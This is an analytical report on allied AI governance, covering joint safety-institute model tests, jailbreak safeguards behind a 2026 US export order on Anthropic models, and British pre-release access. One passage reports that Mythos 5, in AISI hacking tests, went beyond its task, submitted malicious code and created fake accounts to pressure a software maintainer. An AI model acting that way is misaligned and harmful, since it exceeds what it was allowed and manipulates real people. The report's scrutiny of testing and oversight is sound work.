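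The Patriot system treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of hostility. A decision aid could instead show its user that a reply is missing and how much its recommendation depends on that. It could also warn a crew when they lose contact with the wider network. But the Patriot crew already knew their connection was poor, and the rules still let them fire in self-defence. Stricter rules for isolated crews would protect allied aircraft, at some risk to the crews.

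Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but everything they could see supported the computer's mistake. To catch such a mistake, a person needs an independent source of information, such as a flight schedule or a working line to headquarters, and enough time to use it.

Allies also have to share what they learn after an accident. In 2003 British and American investigators exchanged evidence openly, but the RAF Board could not order changes to the Patriot. It recommended sending the Americans its full report and having British liaison officers follow up on the American response. Fourteen months after the Tornado was lost, the public could read a detailed account of the causes. No such account was available nine months after the Kuwaiti shootdown. Unless Kuwait or the United States has briefed them privately, other air forces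 flying there do not know whether the problem lay with the transponders, the ground controllers or the pilot.

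## Allied AI agreements and joint tests of models

Government AI testers depend on their allies to tell them about dangers they have not seen themselves. If a British institute finds that a model can coach an amateur through growing a virus, its Japanese and Australian counterparts need to know before people in their countries start using it. Since 2024 allies have made two broad civilian agreements on AI, one on testing and one on supply chains, but neither appears to require members to pass on such a warning. Allies also have narrower arrangements, including a testing agreement between Britain and the United States, AUKUS and NATO commitments on military AI, and a G7 plan for access to models.

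### What the members agreed to do

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to develop common ways of testing advanced AI. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

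The supply-chain agreement is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the minerals, chips, factories and ports that AI depends on. The initiative has produced two declarations. The United States and six other governments signed the founding one on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). More signed later, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group. A smaller number signed the second, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, on 15 November 2026.

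Reports differ on how many governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times story on the day of the signing, counted nine. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) listed ten by name from the State Department's press release. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the same ten. Ten is almost certainly correct, since the State Department hosted the signing. The count of nine may come from misreading "nine partners" as the total number of governments.

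| | International Network | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | 15 November 2026 |
| Members of both | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | The same six |
| Other members | Canada, European Union, France, Kenya | India, Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| Legal force | Voluntary forum | Political declaration |
| Agreed work | Joint tests, shared research, common testing practices | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure, with five proposed working groups |

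Members of the network don't have to accept one another's test results, delay a release, or warn the others if they discover a dangerous ability. In their founding mission statement, they planned to share test results "as appropriate", which gives each member about as much discretion as the "ad hoc arrangements" clause of the Quebec Agreement gave the Americans.

The San Francisco signatories affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", but published accounts of the declaration mention no duty to report a dangerous model, accept an ally's test or hold a model back. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no treaty-like obligations and that any specific measures depend on later decisions. Funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced plans in March 2026 to put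 $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chips, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had provided.

The signatories were mainly worried about theft, illicit transfers, hostile control of infrastructure and dependence on too few suppliers. Models that are dangerous when ordinary customers use them are a different problem, but an official who saw only a headline about an "agreement on AI security" could easily believe the allies had dealt with both. One of the proposed working groups, on security and resilience, could take up dangerous models if its members wanted it to.

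Voluntary agreements can still help. In a stag hunt, where each ally prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, a public promise to hold models back for joint tests would give each ally a reason to expect the others to do the same. But these governments have not publicly promised to hold any models back, so the agreements they signed do little to reassure an ally that doubts its partners. A strict duty to share findings would have drawbacks. Companies might give an institute less access if it had to tell nine others what it found, and a detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon is itself dangerous. A duty to warn without giving the details would avoid most of these problems.

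### Three joint tests

Before an institute can rely on an ally's test, it has to know whether its own test would give the same result. The network's members have studied this in three joint exercises. The exercises focused more on the testing methods than on the models, and their results are most useful as evidence about those methods.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They used a set of school maths problems and a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. In the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the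 results.

| Institute | Maths: correct answers | Reading: score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The 6.5-point gap in maths was a surprise. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on how much the model could write, which can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. The other was the program that extracts the final answer, which can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Once the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the errors it had first recorded were caused by the test settings.

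In the reading test, the teams deliberately varied their instructions. The British gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and the Singaporeans added four examples. The Americans asked it to reason first and spent longer refining their wording. The highest and lowest scores differed by 9.4 points. If the allies had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States.

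The network presented its second exercise, on languages, in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). On average, human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

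A third model also marked the answers, and it disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In one prompt, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI marker accepted the answer because it was factual and came with a warning. The human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user to go ahead. This was the most common kind of disagreement, so an institute relying on an AI marker would tend to overestimate a model's safeguards.

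The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. In the part led by Singapore, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the markers looked for fraud and leaks of private information. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%. A "fail" did not always mean harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong for reasons like these.

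Human and AI markers disagreed on 15–41% of these tasks, depending on the language and the AI marker. The tasks were harder to judge than those in February, which probably explains much of the increase. But the organisers had also moved the AI markers' verdicts off the main sheet, after complaints that seeing them might influence the human markers. Some of the agreement in the second exercise may have come from people following the AI markers' verdicts. Cymek's image inspectors likewise searched less when they could see a partner's marks.

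In the other part, which Britain led, the British and Australian institutes and the European Commission's AI Office gave two models hacking puzzles. They first ran a common baseline, and then each changed different settings. The choice of puzzle set affected the results most. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect overall, unlike in the 2024 reading test. The testers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely words. As they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier puzzles fell by about 39%, while the other model's results hardly changed.

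Only the 2024 maths test gives a clean measure of how much institutes differ when they think they are running the same test. In the two later exercises, Singapore ran the main language tests for everyone. The American institute took part in neither, although the third exercise used its software for the harder hacking puzzles. Since then the network has concentrated on written guidance, which members continued to develop in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

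### How one model can both pass and fail

Two allies testing the same model can reach opposite verdicts if their tests differ only in how many attempts they allow and how they count them. Suppose they agree that a model passes if it solves fewer than 20 of 40 hacking tasks, and otherwise needs extra safeguards before release. The model they test always solves 10 tasks, never solves another 10, and has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of the remaining 20.

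If an institute allows one attempt per task, the model will solve the 10 easy tasks and about 4 of the 20 uncertain ones, which it has a 20% chance of solving on each attempt. That total of 14 is few enough to pass. A second institute allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of failing all ten attempts at an uncertain task is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the model has about an 89% chance of solving each one. It will solve about 28 tasks in total, which is too many to pass.

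| Method | Tasks solved, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 14 | Pass |
| Ten attempts, average success rate | 14 | Pass |
| Five attempts, any success counts | 23 | Fail |
| Ten attempts, any success counts | 28 | Fail |

Extra attempts can change the verdict if the institute counts a task as solved after any success, but if it averages the attempts, they only make the average more precise. Tasks that a model solves only sometimes are common. Of the 79 hacking puzzles in the third exercise's easier set, one model solved 39 in only some of its ten attempts, and the other model did so with 45.

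Both methods can be right because they measure different things. A criminal who can try again for a few cents needs only one success, so counting any success is the better guide to misuse. If a failed attempt would alert the victim, the result of a single attempt is more relevant. The second institute would be making a mistake if it cancelled its own test because it heard that the model had "passed the hacking test".

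Translation errors can also distort test results. In the third exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that went with it, so the tool failed. In some harmless tasks, the marking rules counted this as the agent's failure. A safe model could therefore look worse in Telugu than in English.

### When different methods help

Many testers would say that institutes should use different methods, because different tests catch different flaws. The exercises support this. One hacking puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and 4 of one model's 10 attempts failed because of it. Any institute that reused the puzzle would also reproduce this error. In the language exercise, Canadian markers noticed that a prompt about infringing T. S. Eliot's copyright made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

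Differences between the institutes also exposed the fault in Singapore's maths test. If all three had used Singapore's settings, they would all have reported about 90% and had no reason to look further. They noticed the problem only because they had expected their results to agree. If Singapore had used its own maths questions, they could have blamed its lower score on harder questions. Using different methods is therefore most informative when the testers also have something in common to compare, such as the same questions.

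Testing a model in different ways is most useful for finding dangers. If one institute gets a model to write a working cyberattack, that result stands even if a second institute tried another way and failed, because the first can show the second how it did it. Allies who want to find as many dangers as possible should therefore test in different ways and follow up every alarm, although this will produce more false alarms. If two institutes each wrongly flag 5% of safe models, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will wrongly flag nearly 10%.

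Variety in testing methods causes trouble when allies want reassurance or a comparison. A report that an institute found nothing is only as reassuring as its search was thorough, and finding nothing in one attempt is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in ten. Allies can't apply a common limit, rank two models or follow one model's progress over time if each of them measures something different. Averaging the results doesn't help either. The two institutes in the worked example would report that the model had solved 35% and 70% of the tasks, and the average of 52% measures neither of the things they set out to test. A company could also quote whichever result was more favorable to its model.

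But when allies all use the same test, they can have less checking than they think. Nine governments and institutes took part in the second exercise, but they did not all test the models independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), an analysis of African evaluation projects, points out that Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test, and had no recorded right to do so. Its markers contributed knowledge of Kiswahili, but they worked on results from Singapore's platform and were not in a position to discover a fault in it. Kenya had more influence in the third exercise, for which it wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

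The hacking part of the third exercise suggests a sensible compromise. Each institute first runs the same baseline test, so that faults show up as differences between their results, and then varies the test and reports what it changed. After the 2024 exercise, the three institutes also discussed recording their plans before testing and reporting a range of scores instead of a single score. With such a record, an ally could tell whether a "pass" was relevant to its own question.

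The three institutes found their error in 2024 because their experts met every week and could share everything, including the model's answers. Sharing was easy because anyone could download the model. If a model is unreleased, the company may not let the institutes share their records with each other, and they might have to settle a similar disagreement by comparing little more than their final scores.

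## The American export order on two Anthropic models, June 2026

Allies can test or use an American model only as long as the American government lets them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The dispute started with a flaw in one model's safeguards, and officials and Anthropic gave very different accounts of how serious it was.

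### Two versions of one model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is better than all but the best human specialists at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anyone could use Fable 5, because Anthropic had added classifiers, AI systems that spot dangerous requests and divert them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked the safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic offered it only to Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that used it mainly to fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them.

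Anthropic admitted at the launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. In brief testing, AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

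Some officials were uneasy about who was using Mythos. Glasswing had begun in April with an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and 12 American partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut it off when asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. But the episode damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

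### From the warning to the withdrawal

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

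The Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The partners were all American, but their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline, returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5*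 (2026) that it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 access for Glasswing's foreign members.

### Why the order reached allies

An export control requires government permission before a technology goes abroad or becomes available to foreign nationals. The Commerce Department often sets these controls in public rules that apply to every company. It can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

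Is-informed letters are quick partly because they don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic order had not gone through an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. So the State Department, whose job includes dealing with allies, had no formal opportunity to ask how the order would affect them.

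Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg (2026) obtained, required a licence for transfers of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The second half of that phrase relies on the American concept of a deemed export, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The letter had no exception for allies, so a French ministry needed a licence just as a customer in Beijing did, and so did a Canadian on a work visa at Anthropic's own offices.

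The law probably did not stretch this far. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries that includes China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, similarly argues that a person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's inner workings. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

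The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut them down worldwide. This probably didn't dismay the officials, who had spent much of that Friday asking the company to take the models down.

### What each party knew and assumed

The right-hand column of this table is partly inference from how each party behaved.

| Party | What it knew | What it seems to have assumed |
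|---|---|---|
| Commerce and the White House | Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic was refusing to deal with a serious flaw |
| Anthropic | Testers had found no universal jailbreak, and officials knew the launch date | Officials had accepted the launch and the known limits of the safeguards |
| Amazon | Its own researchers' results | Unclear; Jassy presented the problem as one for the whole industry |
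| CAISI | How the safeguards did in its own tests, though it is unclear when it ran them | Unclear |
| Allied users | Anthropic had given or offered them access | Anthropic's consent was enough to keep it |

Amazon's role is only partly confirmed. Anthropic has stated that Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the order. Several news organisations reported that Jassy called officials, but they relied on unnamed sources. Amazon said only that governments sometimes ask its advice on security. Kessler neither confirmed nor denied that Jassy had raised concerns, and said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest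 AI models* that these companies had also bypassed the safeguards, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. None of these accounts shows that Jassy asked for a ban, and Amazon had little to gain from one because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

CAISI's role is less clear. Kessler said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and when asked who had done it, he pointed to CAISI. But a White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings, and did not mention a CAISI test. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, and CAISI had done the tests by 12 June, it could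 have given Lutnick this important information if someone had asked. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) who had prepared the technical evaluations, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem.

### How serious was the flaw?

The government's case started from Anthropic's own warnings, made for months, that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the general public. The company was now offering one to the public with safeguards that a customer had got round in two days. Officials could reverse a mistaken withdrawal, but not an attack on a bank or a power grid. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House also suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though it was unclear which organisation had used the model or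 how.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. A senior official complained to Fox Business about the company's "recklessness". Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed an executive order inviting companies to show their models to the government before release. According to several of Fox's sources, officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the executive order.

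Anthropic gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned that if every flaw of this size led to a recall, no company could release a new model.

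Later tests supported Anthropic on this point. Amazon's report included one case in which Fable 5 wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight completed it. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, either of which could have repeated the tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

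Officials still had some reason to fear that something worse would follow. Anthropic's statement correctly said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it left out AISI's progress towards one, which the company had disclosed three days earlier.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. On the call with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not promise to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. These accounts are mostly compatible, because Amodei thought the flaw was trivial and wanted to see the evidence before recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, while the officials felt they already had "proof". A request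 for more time would have sounded to them like stalling.

### Allies ask for access

Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, including health care, power and water, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. When Britain asked for an exemption, the White House said there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported in *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

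On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks still under way on how ENISA would keep the model secure, and the export order interrupted them. Some reports, including The Next Web's, list ENISA among the organisations that lost access. But the European Commission said on 1 July that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), so by that account the EU lost only an offer of access.

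The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Évian in France three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats who described the idea to reporters had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. The National (2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, argued that safe access was in everyone's interest because the allies already used one another's technology and their financial systems were connected. The summit ended with a pledge of closer coordination. President Macron of France expected progress on access within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

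Lutnick approved a group of trusted partners nine days later, but it included no allied government or company. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that a scheme for selected countries would also increase other countries' fears of being left behind.

The dispute continued at the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Washington had lifted the order by then but still decided which allies could use the models best at hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes European governments that had tired of waiting and begun building their own military AI. She correctly expected almost no official comment on the dispute at the summit. In the declaration, NATO's leaders said they were "adopting powerful AI models", but did not say who would supply them or whether a supplier's government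 could switch them off.

### Misunderstanding, conflict or precaution

The American government and Anthropic shared the main goal of keeping Mythos's abilities away from criminals and hostile states, but they were also feuding. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Some commentators suspected the order was a punishment. The timing fits a security scare better, since officials had let the launch go ahead and then acted within a day of hearing from Amazon. But the feud probably made them quicker to believe that Amodei was being obstructive.

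Officials would have had little reason to issue the order that Friday if they had known that ordinary models could do what Amazon had seen Fable 5 do, and that Anthropic would train a new classifier to block the technique. On those grounds, the order passes the working test for a coordination failure, which is whether true beliefs would have prevented it. But Anthropic told officials about the other models the same day, and they either didn't believe it or didn't think it mattered. The NSA had also wanted controls before anybody found the flaw, so some restriction on Mythos might well have come later in the summer anyway. As with Skybolt, a misunderstanding explains the timing and much of the bitterness, but the two sides also had a real dispute over who decides when a dangerous model is safe enough to release.

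For the allies, the order was a case of abandonment. American officials evidently knew that it hit allies and kept it in place, since Lutnick's letter explicitly applied to the whole world and the White House flatly turned Britain down. Allied governments were wrong to think that an agreement with Anthropic secured their access. Had they known better, they could have prepared for a cut-off, but they could not have prevented it.

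Taking Fable 5 offline for a few days was a defensible precaution. Officials had a credible report and little time, and the model's own maker called its abilities dangerous. Including Mythos 5 is much harder to defend. That model had no safeguards against hacking, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards revealed nothing new about it. Only vetted organisations could use it. The suspicion about China could justify acting on Mythos, and officials may have had secret evidence for it. But the usual is-informed letter, aimed at particular customers, would have addressed that suspicion without cutting off hospitals and water companies in allied countries.

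### Security during the 18 days

The shutdown stopped anyone from misusing Fable 5. That benefit was small if the known jailbreak gave attackers nothing that other models didn't already offer. It was larger if somebody was close to finding a serious jailbreak, which AISI's early progress suggests was possible. But the order's terms also barred AISI from the model, so its testers, who had come closest to finding the kind of jailbreak the government feared, may have had to stop work.

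Defenders lost more than attackers, who could still use every other model on the market. American members of Glasswing went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign members for longer. Hendrix (2026) notes in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that many close allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. These allies may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. But The Next Web reported that Glasswing's European members lost access without notice, and its report did not distinguish between versions.

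No one has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired or the attacks that the shutdown prevented, and none of these accounts links a major attack to the shutdown. Security was probably a little worse overall during the 18 days, especially outside the United States. The damage to trust may last longer. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that the administration had been urging other countries to build on American AI. French politicians responded to the order by calling for faster support for Mistral, a French developer.

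Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the American government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale might have helped Bessent and Amodei discuss how serious the jailbreak was, rather than argue about whether the company was taking it seriously.

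The procedure behind the order has changed less. Fortune (2026) called it a licensing system with opaque rules that officials seemed to be inventing as they went. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Anthropic made its promises to Washington, and its announcement included no similar promise to warn allied governments of a dangerous jailbreak or to keep their testers' access open. In September the United States made a new request that directly concerned British testers.

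## British access to unreleased American models, 2024–2026

AISI has no legal right to test American models before release, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. From early 2024 the leading companies usually gave it access. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. By the time newspapers reported a reversal in October, Anthropic had released at least one very capable model that AISI had not tested.

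### What Britain had been promised

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023, and it began testing unreleased models within about three months. On 2 April 2024 it announced an agreement with its American counterpart, now called CAISI. According to AISI, the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. They published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

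NIST (2025), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made "concrete security improvements" because of CAISI's work with AISI. The two institutes were still working together in July 2026, a month after the American export order barred AISI from two Anthropic models. That July they assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models.

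But neither institute owns the models, so they can share access only if the companies agree. The companies' promises are voluntary, so each company can decide which version AISI sees, for how long, and whether to wait for the results before releasing it. The 2024 agreement was also a memorandum between the two institutes, which no other part of the American government had signed. One part of that government can undo what another has promised, as the British had learned from the McMahon Act.

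*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that the voluntary government preview in Trump's June executive order was to come before any other "trusted partner" had access, and that a classified threshold would determine which models it covered. British officials therefore had some warning that they would have to wait for access, but they could not easily have known for which models.

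### What testers get to see

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model (METR 2026). METR was not paid for the work and had 10 business days of access through an API, which let it send requests to the model on Anthropic's computers.

METR tested whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It gave the model five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about abstract concepts. Anthropic had concluded that the model was far from able to replace its researchers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus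 5.5, the outside testing was consistent with these conclusions. METR's results therefore gave the company little reason to change the model.

METR did not assess the alignment of Opus 5.5 (whether it reliably acts as intended) or check whether it complied with the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An official who read only that outsiders had tested the model could easily assume they had looked for everything AISI looks for.

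An AISI test of Mythos 5 had more effect, although it took place after that model's release. In July 2026 AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers gave it internet access, as a real attacker would have, and ran it without the anti-hacking safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI said the incident caused no real-world harm.

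Anthropic afterwards raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in hacking tests, probably including AISI's. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. Before resuming most of its work around 1 October, it tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

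### The White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Like Mythos 5, it was a less restricted version of a public model, in this case Fable 5.1, and it was better at hacking than any model the company had released before. Kelly (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had not received the model, although similar American organisations had. According to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release.

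Politico revealed the White House request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had joined the June call with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

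The security argument supports giving American agencies early access. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can find them in government networks, and agencies that see it first have time to repair them. But they could have had early access while AISI was testing too. Keeping AISI out protects American systems only if British testers might misuse the model, leak what they found or lose control of it. AISI's July test could have supported the worry about losing control, but none of the officials quoted in these reports mentioned it. AISI also described its incident as one of several across the sector, so American testers may not have been any safer.

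Politics may also have played a part. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. If politics was the main motive, better British security would not have helped. The quick reversal suggests it was not the only motive.

The official's claim that this had always been the policy is hard to reconcile with a Business Matters report that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra the week it came out. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and rated it "critical" for its hacking abilities. Perhaps American agencies had finished testing it first, or perhaps the policy was newer or looser than the official implied.

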